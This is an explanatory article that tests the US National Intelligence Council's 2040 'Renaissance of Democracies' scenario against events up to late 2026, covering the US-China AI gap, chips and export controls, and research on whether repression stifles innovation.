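# "Renaissance of Democracies": the US National Intelligence Council's 2040 scenario and how it stands in 2026

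## What does the scenario say, and what kind of forecast is it?

"Renaissance of Democracies" is a short narrative, written as if from 2040, about how the United States and its allies regained world leadership. It is the first of five scenarios in *Global Trends 2040*, a public report by the US National Intelligence Council (NIC) dated March 2021. In the story, governments and companies in democratic countries collaborate on research. Rapid advances in artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and other fields follow, the economy booms, and people come to trust democratic institutions again. Meanwhile, China and Russia decline because repression there has stifled innovation and driven leading scientists and entrepreneurs abroad.

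The NIC is a group of senior analysts inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Curlee and Feinberg (2026), in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, trace that office to a 2004 law that Congress passed after two intelligence failures: the September 11 attacks and the false assessment that Iraq was stockpiling weapons of mass destruction. The NIC's usual products are classified. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), they range from a one-page paper on an urgent matter to a months-long study of an adversary's nuclear capabilities.

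Unlike most of the National Intelligence Council's (NIC) work, Global Trends was public. In the years after the Cold War, some NIC officials thought their colleagues paid too little attention to broad forces such as globalisation. According to *The United States’ difficulty in accepting multipolarity*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies, the series became the government's chief means of thinking 15 to 20 years ahead. The first edition appeared in 1997 and the seventh in 2021. The NIC's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* (2021) identifies the main readers as policymakers at the start of a presidential term, when a new administration works out its national security strategy.

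Global Trends carries less authority than its origin in the National Intelligence Council (NIC) might suggest. In the foreword, the Strategic Futures Group, the NIC unit that wrote the report, says twice that it is not making predictions and concedes that the work is more speculative than most intelligence assessments. The group presents the report as the NIC's own perspective, not as US policy or the official, coordinated view of the intelligence community. In a coordinated judgment, the separate agencies agree on a text or register their dissent, whereas Global Trends does not commit any of them to its contents.

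The National Intelligence Council prepared *Global Trends 2040* carefully, though. The report's acknowledgements list officers from the CIA, the State Department and the Treasury, commissioned studies from think tanks such as Brookings and RAND, and simulations and scenario exercises. The scholars who co-led workshops over three years of research included John Ikenberry of Princeton, a leading defender of the liberal international order, and John Mearsheimer, one of its best-known sceptics.

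### Five stories from three questions

The writers built the report in layers, with less certainty at each. They began with population, environment, economics and technology, where they thought data allowed reasonably confident projections. They went on to the ways in which societies and states might respond, and finished with the scenarios. Three questions shaped these, according to the National Intelligence Council's *Charting the Future Amid Uncertainty*. How severe are the coming global challenges? How do states and other actors engage with the world? And what do states put first? From these the NIC drew five stories, which the National Intelligence Council's *Executive Summary* sketches as follows:

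- *Renaissance of Democracies*: the United States leads a resurgence of open democracies, on the strength of new technology and economic growth.
- *A World Adrift*: the major powers largely ignore international rules, rich democracies stagnate, and China gains influence without taking on global leadership.
- *Competitive Coexistence*: the United States and China restore their trade and both prosper, while they compete over influence, technology and models of government.
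- *Separate Silos*: globalisation breaks down, and the world splits into blocs that aim at self-sufficiency and defence.
- *Tragedy and Mobilization*: after a global food catastrophe, the European Union and China lead a coalition that overhauls policy on climate, resources and poverty.

The rivalry between the United States and China drives the first three. In the other two, larger shocks push it into the background.

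The report's opening scenario, "Renaissance of Democracies", would come true only if several trends that the NIC described elsewhere in the report reversed. The analysts expected an erosion of democracy, widening gaps between what people want and what governments deliver, and a world in which no single state was likely to dominate. World Politics Review's *The U.S. Intelligence Community Looks Ahead With Anxiety* (2021) said that the series to which the report belongs usually makes for "fairly gloomy reading".

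The other two rivalry scenarios cover the same causes as "Renaissance of Democracies" but reach different results. In the National Intelligence Council's *Competitive Coexistence*, China rejects the market-driven policies of the rich democracies and keeps a closed, state-directed system, yet still prospers. After the trade and investment restrictions of the 2020s, each side concludes that it needs the other, and in the 2030s they agree to protect their most important shared economic interests. Technology makes global problems manageable for advanced economies, at least for a while, and neither side achieves technological dominance.

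In the National Intelligence Council's *A World Adrift*, China has many of the same troubles as the West but adapts better, partly because of quick direction from the centre and a political system that represses competing voices. These same traits ruin China in "Renaissance of Democracies". Western governments in *A World Adrift* spend so much on debt, ageing populations and climate disasters that little remains for research, and technology "fails to provide solutions". The scenario also starts with a slow and inefficient vaccine rollout that prolongs the pandemic, whereas "Renaissance of Democracies" starts with successful vaccines, which lead to everything that follows.

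The NIC published three different answers to whether a repressive, state-directed country can keep up: it cannot, it can if trade recovers, and it can while its rivals stagnate. This disagreement is the most useful part of the set for comparing the scenarios with events.

### From vaccines to a democratic revival

*Renaissance of Democracies*, the National Intelligence Council's scenario for 2040, has fewer than a thousand words, most of them under the heading "How we got there". Its story begins with the development and worldwide distribution of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020–21. The vaccines matter mainly because people and governments see what organised science can do and want more of it.

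Research institutes, government agencies, non-governmental organisations and companies then start to share more information and coordinate their research and development across the countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. These are the public–private partnerships mentioned in the scenario's opening paragraph. The NIC does not specify a budget, programme or law for them. Over the next ten years, the partnerships produce a series of breakthroughs that raise productivity and bring an economic boom.

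In the scenario, economic growth and better technology make governments more capable, so they provide better services and security. With more money, they also fight corruption and become more transparent. Public trust rises, and years of social fragmentation are reversed. Education, public awareness and tools that quickly debunk false claims make societies harder to mislead, and political argument becomes "vigorous but civil". The return of trust is the hardest step in the scenario to accept, because the NIC attributes it to better services and the fight against corruption and simply assumes that these are strong enough to mend fragmented societies.

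In the scenario, the United States and its allies in Europe and Asia are the established leaders in several technologies by the mid-2030s. They set international standards together to limit the harm these technologies can do, and go on to cooperate on cyber security, climate change and rules for the seabed, the Arctic and space. To developing countries, democracies look more adaptable, while Chinese promises have gone unfulfilled for years, so Brazil, Indonesia, India and Nigeria "fully embrace transparent democracy". New technology also reaches poorer economies quickly and improves schooling and job skills there.

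China declines over the same period. A complete crackdown on Hong Kong in 2022 begins a decade of harsher repression, and the country fails to cultivate the talent, investment and environment that continuous innovation needs. The NIC adds economic causes that have little to do with censorship or surveillance: an ageing population, high public and private debt, and an inefficient state-directed model that blocks the shift to a consumer-driven economy. By 2029 China is in the middle-income trap, its growth stalled before it reached the income of rich countries. The claim that repression damages research needs to be tested separately from the claim that growth stalls because, with such mixed causes, either could be true without the other.

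Russia declines for other reasons: a stagnating workforce, dependence on energy exports, and infighting among the elite after Vladimir Putin's rule. China and Russia both remain strategic military powers, and weakness makes them more aggressive. Russia threatens to intervene on behalf of ethnic Russians in post-Soviet states outside NATO, and China takes threatening steps in the South China Sea. Both invest in disinformation and in weapons meant to offset American advantages.

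Much of this is too general to check. The statements below are specific enough to serve as markers that a reader can compare with events.

| Marker | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Successful development and worldwide distribution of COVID-19 vaccines | 2020–21 |
| Complete crackdown on Hong Kong, followed by a decade of greater repression | 2022 |
| China in the middle-income trap, with populations in developing countries alienated | by 2029 |
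| Groundbreaking advances and an economic boom in the democracies | the ten years after the vaccines, so to about 2031 |
| The United States and its allies established as leaders in several technologies | by the mid-2030s |
| Leading Chinese and Russian scientists and entrepreneurs seek asylum in the United States and Europe | before 2040 |
| Brazil, Indonesia, India and Nigeria fully embrace transparent democracy | before 2040 |

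Even these leave room for dispute. The NIC set no threshold for a "complete" crackdown and no measure of technological leadership. All four of the developing countries already held competitive elections in 2021, so the test for them depends on what "fully" means. A trap is hard to diagnose on a given date because growth has to stay low for years. The 2029 marker could also hold alongside its apparent opposite in "A World Adrift", where China becomes the world's largest economy by 2030. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it could match American output with about a quarter of the income per head.

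### The place of AI

The scenario mentions AI twice, once with biotech as a subject of the new research networks and once at the top of a list of technologies in which the allies lead by the mid-2030s. AI is followed on that list by robotics, the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors and network connections), biotech, energy storage and additive manufacturing (3D printing). The plot doesn't depend on AI in particular, and a boom that came from cheap batteries and new medicines would fit the text equally well.

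The NIC set out its expectations for AI in an earlier chapter, *Technology*. It wrote that by 2040 AI would benefit almost every aspect of life, for example through better healthcare, safer transport, personalised education and higher crop yields. AI would transform almost all industries, creating some kinds of job and eliminating others, and many people would work in teams with machines. Countries that could afford to develop and adopt AI early would gain disproportionately, in war as well as in business. The NIC committed itself to very little on artificial general intelligence, a system able to match or exceed human understanding and learning. On a chart of AI's trajectory, it described the "emergence and capability" of such a system as "unclear".

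The chapter also leaves open whether state-led or open economies will win, while in "Renaissance of Democracies" the open economies do. The National Intelligence Council thought state-led economies may be better at concentrating resources, including data, but may lack the benefits of open and competitive environments. It also called public–private partnerships critical to many past breakthroughs, but warned that the interests of companies and nations "do not naturally align", since a firm wants a global market and a government wants control over sensitive technology. The scenario does not mention this conflict.

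### Why nobody can score it

US intelligence agencies share a standard vocabulary for likelihood. Curlee and Feinberg credit an ODNI directive on analytic standards with establishing it, so that readers could compare different agencies' products. The National Intelligence Council used such terms throughout its findings on trends. For example, it wrote that demographic shifts "almost certainly" will aggravate disparities in economic opportunity, and that Asian economies are "unlikely" to reach the output per head of the advanced ones. Its scenarios don't use these terms, which is normal in scenario work. *Scenarios of evolving global order*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, has a similar notice that the exercise makes no predictions and ranks no scenario as more probable than another.

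The omission matters because a forecast can't be scored this way without a probability. Suppose the NIC had given a 70% chance that China would be in the middle-income trap by 2029. In 2029, one could count the outcome as 1 if it had happened and 0 if it had not, then square the difference between that number and 0.7. The result, known as a Brier score, would be 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it did not. The average score over many such forecasts would show how good the forecaster was.

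A long story is also unlikely to come true in full, even if each part is plausible. If a story has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The failure of the complete scenario would therefore be only weak evidence of poor forecasting. The five scenarios also do not cover every possibility, so evidence against one is not automatically evidence for the other four.

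A narrower and more useful test is whether the scenario's markers have appeared on time. Readers can also test its causal claims as general claims: that partnerships between government and business produce technological leadership, that repression stifles innovation, and that growth restores trust. Matches with real events matter most where the scenarios disagree, as they do on how Chinese innovation fares under tighter political control. Chinese pressure in the South China Sea fits both "Renaissance of Democracies" and "Competitive Coexistence", so it doesn't help readers choose between them.

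### The end of the series

The NIC never published a sequel. On August 20, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganisation that, according to ODNI (2025), would shrink the office by more than 40% and save over $700 million a year. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* says Gabbard abolished the Strategic Futures Group because it had neglected its purpose and members of a "deep state" had used it to push a partisan agenda. Her team had also reviewed and rejected a draft of the 2025 Global Trends report, which, in ODNI's account, broke professional standards of analysis to promote a political agenda contrary to the president's national security priorities.

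ODNI cited no passage from the draft and did not say which standards the draft broke, so outsiders cannot judge the charge of bad analysis. The complaint about priorities is separate, because an assessment can contradict a president's priorities and still be accurate.

Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, denied that the reports had ever pursued a political agenda, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Former officials pointed to the report's coverage of climate change, which had become awkward for an administration that favoured fossil fuels. The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* defends the reports more fully, arguing that almost no other intelligence product is so removed from current policy debates, because the reports look decades ahead and identify problems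 without proposing solutions. The 2021 scenarios indeed make no recommendations, but the choice of subjects can still carry a slant, and climate change runs through all five scenarios.

A revival would be difficult. As Straight Arrow News noted, each edition took months of work under the outgoing administration, so a new government that wanted one would first have to assemble a team. The NIC has also shrunk. In June 2026 Bill Pulte, who led ODNI for a time after Gabbard resigned, dismissed at least 21 of its career staff, by Curlee and Feinberg's count. CBS News's *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026) cites a source who said that the people who left ODNI in that month's cuts had no tasks or outdated ones. The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as the new director in July, as ABC News reported in *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence*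 (2026). ODNI still publishes a yearly survey of threats, but its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) primarily covers the next twelve months.

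## Do the United States and its allies lead in AI, and did public–private partnerships bring it about?

The United States leads in AI at the end of 2026, by three to eight months according to the year's main estimates. Its allies build few of the leading models, but they make much of the equipment that the lead depends on. The NIC's scenario describes the allies as established leaders in the mid-2030s, so it is too early to judge that part, and a lead of months could disappear well before then. The scenario attributes their leadership to joint research by governments and companies, which is easier to judge now.

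### How far ahead are American models?

The longest record comes from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this index, American companies built every frontier model (the most capable model of its time) from 2023 to the end of 2025, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4, and never fell below four months. To measure the gap on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score and finds the last day when the leading American model scored no higher. Differences of up to one point count as ties.

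Estimates for 2026 are harder to reconcile. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, relays two percentages, one from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index and one from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence. Two other estimates cover only open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. One is by Epoch AI, and the other is by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

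| Source | Date | Models compared with the American frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | All Chinese models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | All Chinese models | 2.7% |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight models only | 4 months on average |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Autumn 2026 | All Chinese models | About 3% |
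| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Open-weight models only (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |

Some of the disagreement comes only from measuring the gap in different units. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.99 in Epoch AI's data from the end of that year. The highest-scoring Chinese model at the time, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.28, 8.7 points lower. Epoch AI finds that frontier scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. At that rate, 8.7 points equals about 7.5 months.

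The same 8.7 points are 5.7% of Gemini's score, but that percentage means very little because the ECI has no natural zero. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting one model at 130 and another at 150. If it had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the gap would have been 16%. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15% early in 2026 and 9% in May, while Stanford put it at 2.7% in March, but these figures can't be combined into a trend because they come from different scales.

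Epoch AI also recalculates past scores as new results come in. In its data of 1 September 2026, the best Chinese model of November 2025 was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, with 146.11, and Gemini 3 Pro had fallen to 153.06. The gap for that month had shrunk to 7 points, or six months. In the same data, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 had 157.33 against 162.48 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a gap of 5.2 points, which is about 3%, or about 4.4 months.

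The lag also depends on the date of the count, because it grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model had not changed. The lag is therefore smallest on launch day, when journalists write about it.

This explains some of the excitement over Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, went further and titled a report "China has caught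 up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Kimi K3 came out only five weeks after Claude Fable 5 but scored below it. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind at the release of its weights.

Estimates of the gap depend most on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's report put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a public mathematics contest, V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78% respectively. CAISI is part of the US government, which is one of the two competitors, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. Epoch AI also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests. A plausible reason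 is that their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. I would therefore give more weight to the longer estimates than to the headlines.

The gap also varies by task. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a joint British and American test in which models attacked a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. Yet Kimi K3 ranked first when developers compared website code without knowing which model had written it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Even in cyber security the gap has narrowed. Import AI (2026) reported that UK AISI put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

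Counting only open-weight Chinese models instead of all Chinese models makes less difference, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Qwen3-Max is an exception, but it scored 0.02 points higher than the best Chinese open-weight model in Epoch AI's 2025 data.

Unreleased models matter more. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in June, and a Chinese company releases an equal model in September. Public comparisons show a lag of three months, but the American laboratory had its model eight months before the Chinese release. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Chinese companies can do the same, so public figures understate the gap only if American laboratories hold their models back longer.

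### Chips, export controls and money

The United States leads by much more in computing power than in models. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that its chips equal about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for AI hardware. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

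China is short of advanced chips, and US export controls are a main reason. Huawei will make roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). It can't meet demand even at home and has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). China isn't short of electricity or buildings. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, little more than twice as much.

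Chinese companies can partly get around the controls, however. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Chinese companies also rent chips that stay abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts this remote capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million is about twelve times Horinger's capacity, so a map of chip locations understates the computing capacity Chinese developers can use.

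Washington could also give up much of the advantage by allowing chip exports to China. Exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

American companies also spend and earn far more than Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. That is triple its 2025 spending and nearly eight times the estimated cost of the Horinger site. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

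### What the allies contribute

America's allies are well behind China in AI models. Mistral Medium 3.5, which the French company Mistral released in April 2026, had an ECI of 142.51, compared with 151.00 for Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same week as Mistral's model, had 161.71. At a pace of 14 points a year, the French model was about 16 months behind the American one. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company.

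The allies are indispensable to chipmaking. Nvidia designs its chips in California, and TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung produce most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Japanese companies supply essential materials and tools.

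Export controls work only because these countries hold such positions and several of their governments have also restricted sales. Memory is now Huawei's tightest constraint. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. The real alliance most resembles the scenario's here, although its members are cooperating to withhold technology, which the NIC's story never mentions.

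### Who uses Chinese models?

China's strongest position is in cheap, open-weight models, which are free to download. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, by Mozilla's count. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led in the 30 days to 7 October, with about 85 trillion tokens (fragments of words), according to China Daily. China is also ahead of the United States in open-weight models. On 3 December, the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

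OpenRouter's data probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market, because the service attracts developers who compare prices and doesn't record what companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Mozilla's survey of developers found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Still, price matters to most users, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 was priced well below competing American models. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. According to Mozilla, Washington considered a ban but decided against it.

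In the scenario, China has alienated people in developing countries by 2029, and advanced technology spreads quickly to poorer economies in a world led by democracies. Cheap Chinese AI models could produce the same spread while improving China's standing.

### Biotech, robots and batteries

AI is one of six technologies on the NIC's list, and China looks stronger in several of the others. In biotech, the data company GlobalData counted more than 7,000 clinical trials registered in China in 2024, against about 6,000 in the United States. About three in ten of the larger deals in which big drug companies licensed outside medicines that year involved a Chinese firm, according to the database DealForma. The deals show that Chinese laboratories produce drugs that big companies want, but neither figure shows that China leads. A count of trials doesn't measure how original the drugs are, and the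 buyers in such deals are mostly Western companies with the money and sales networks to bring a drug to the world market.

China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2025*. This doesn't show that China makes the best robots, and Japan, an American ally, remains a major manufacturer. Energy storage is the clearest case against the scenario, since China makes more than three-quarters of the batteries sold worldwide, according to the International Energy Agency's *The battery industry has entered a new phase* (2025).

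### Did partnerships produce the lead?

Competing private companies paid for most of the American lead in AI, which did not come from research networks like those in ODNI's *Scenarios for 2040*. Epoch AI estimates that five of these companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The leading American laboratories keep their best models closed, while most of their Chinese rivals publish theirs, the reverse of what the scenario describes.

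Government helped by paying for decades of university research in computing and by subsidising chip factories in the United States through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The nearest match to the NIC's networks is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025 to connect the Energy Department's laboratories, data and supercomputers with companies' AI. But American companies already led in 2023, when Epoch AI's record begins, so the Genesis Mission can't have caused the lead. Allied governments did share information in their joint test of Kimi K3, though they were measuring a model and not developing one.

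Since mid-2026 the government has dealt with the companies mainly as an overseer. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

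The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is closer to a partnership. Its commitments are voluntary. Under the timetable the White House announced in December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These measures are meant to control risk, so they resemble the standards that the scenario's democracies set in the 2030s more than the joint research that comes first in the scenario.

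The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how badly the relationship can go when the government is a customer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

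The NIC left this kind of conflict between company and government out of its scenario. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

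## Has repression stifled innovation in China?

Repression has not stopped China from innovating. Its best AI models are only months behind the American ones, and it dominates several other industries, even though political control has tightened since the NIC began work on its scenario. Repression may still have slowed China down, but that is harder to establish because nobody can observe how China would have done under a freer government.

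The scenario tells China's decline as a series of events, but it rests on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

- Free inquiry and secure property favour innovation.
- Repression removes both and drives scientists and founders abroad.
- State direction wastes capital.
- Innovation therefore dries up, and growth stalls.

Property comes in only by implication: in ODNI's text, investors leave China for economies with "robust private sectors".

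### Does freedom produce innovation?

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence that democracy helps an economy. It covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, including 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. Countries tend to become democratic during a slump, so part of the growth that follows is only recovery. To account for this, the economists compared countries with similar recent GDP, some of which became democratic while others did not. They also studied transitions that were part of regional waves, since these often depend more on a country's neighbours than on its own economic prospects. All the methods showed that 25 years after a transition, GDP per head was roughly 20 to 25% higher than it would otherwise have been.

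A gain of 20% over 25 years is a lot of money, but it adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year, the difference between growing at 5% and at 5.7%. An effect of this size can't stop a fast-growing autocracy from growing. The 20% estimate may also be too high. Eberhardt, an economist at the University of Nottingham, allowed the effect to differ between countries and found an average long-run gain of 10%.

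A bigger problem for the scenario is that democracy doesn't seem to increase innovation. Acemoglu and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital don't explain, which is the closest thing in their data to a measure of innovation. Their three estimates of the effect after 25 years are about −12%, −3% and +7%. The study supports the NIC's view that democracy makes countries richer, but the gains seem to come from more investment, schooling, health care and economic reform.

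Research on patents is divided. *Does democracy cause innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) covered 156 countries and found that democracies innovate more than autocracies, but that becoming a democracy does not directly increase the number of patents, their citations or their originality. *Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) examined a narrower kind of freedom in 157 countries. When academic freedom rose by one standard deviation, patent applications were 41% higher two years later and citations were 29% higher after five years.

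To show that academic freedom causes more patenting, Audretsch and colleagues predicted a country's current academic freedom from either its past academic freedom or its level of liberal democracy. Using liberal democracy works only if it affects patents through academic freedom alone, which is hard to believe because democracies also differ from other countries in their courts, schools and trade. It is safer to read the 41% as a correlation.

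China fits that correlation badly. It has required a Party-appointed leader in every university department since 2013, and its academic freedom score fell by 0.12 between 2011 and 2021, to below 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet China is among the countries that file the most patents, even if subsidies for filing have inflated its count. The American academic freedom score fell by 0.15 in the same decade, from a much higher level.

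The working paper *How Does Democratization Affect the Production of Knowledge?* (Tayebi, 2021) suggests how both results could be right. It found that democratization increases research output in business and the social sciences, but not in other fields or in patents. A government can suppress most research on its own record without restricting research in fields such as battery chemistry.

### When repression pays for research

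Critics objected early that closed societies can be technologically strong. Days after the NIC published its report, Steven Aftergood (2021), who wrote on government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, remarked in *A Resurgence of Democracy in 2040?* that it would be "highly convenient" if freedom guaranteed technological superiority. He cited a study of Russian robotics that described many inventive uses, including autonomous weapons and drones. This example is narrow, since a state can run an inventive military programme while the rest of its economy stagnates, as the Soviet Union did.

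Repression creates demand for some kinds of AI. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied Chinese makers of facial-recognition software. They combined records of local unrest with records of government purchases and of the software each company registered with the industry ministry. After unrest, local police bought more facial recognition. Where the police had already bought a lot of it, weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

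The companies gained too. Two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6%. The increase included software for commercial customers, and the company became three times as likely to start exporting. The winners had not been producing software any faster before their contracts, which is evidence against the explanation that better companies simply win more contracts. Police contracts also had a larger effect than contracts with other public bodies in the same places. One likely reason is that a company can use what it learns from police footage in its commercial products.

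Beraja and colleagues don't claim that Chinese AI in general grew out of repression, and they describe most of the new products as small inventions. Every company in the study is Chinese, so the comparison can't show how much one-party rule holds all of them back. It is also unclear whether the result extends to language models, which learn mainly from text, because the state's data is less useful for them and censorship is an added burden.

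In *Autocracy 2.0*, the Dartmouth political scientist Jennifer Lind (2025) argues that China escaped what Samuel Huntington called the king's dilemma, in which an autocrat must choose between control and growth because the methods that secure power also discourage invention. She attributes this to "smart authoritarianism", which China developed partly by studying Singapore. In her account, the Party censors subtly, uses digital surveillance to prevent dissent, and gives universities and private companies room to work. *How China achieved innovation without freedom* (Lind, 2025) cites as evidence China's tenth place in the Global Innovation Index, ahead of Japan, Germany and France, and the drone maker DJI, which has over 70% of the world market.

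In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*, Lind said that a smart authoritarian government knowingly gives up some growth and innovation to stay in power. Lind also rejects the idea that autocracies innovate better than democracies. Lind and the NIC therefore disagree about how much repression reduces growth and innovation. Lind's theory is weak because it allows for both tightening and loosening control, so almost any Chinese policy fits it. To test it, one would need to know in advance how much repression is too much.

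### Hong Kong and the technology companies

The scenario's crackdown on Hong Kong has largely happened, and it came earlier than in the scenario. Beijing imposed a national security law in June 2020, before the NIC published its report, and in 2021 it rewrote the election rules so that only approved "patriots" could stand. The newspaper *Apple Daily* closed that year after police arrested its editors and the authorities froze its assets. Hong Kong passed a further security law in March 2024, and that November a court jailed 45 opposition politicians and activists over an unofficial primary election. The crackdown probably had little effect on AI, because most of China's leading model developers work in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen.

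The campaign against technology companies is a better test of whether insecure property deters innovation. In November 2020 regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. Ma then disappeared from public view for about three months. Beraja and colleagues write that he was detained. In 2021 the government fined Alibaba, which Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) and banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Lind writes that the campaign destroyed a huge amount of national wealth but the government has eased up considerably since 2023. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping received Ma and other founders at a televised meeting.

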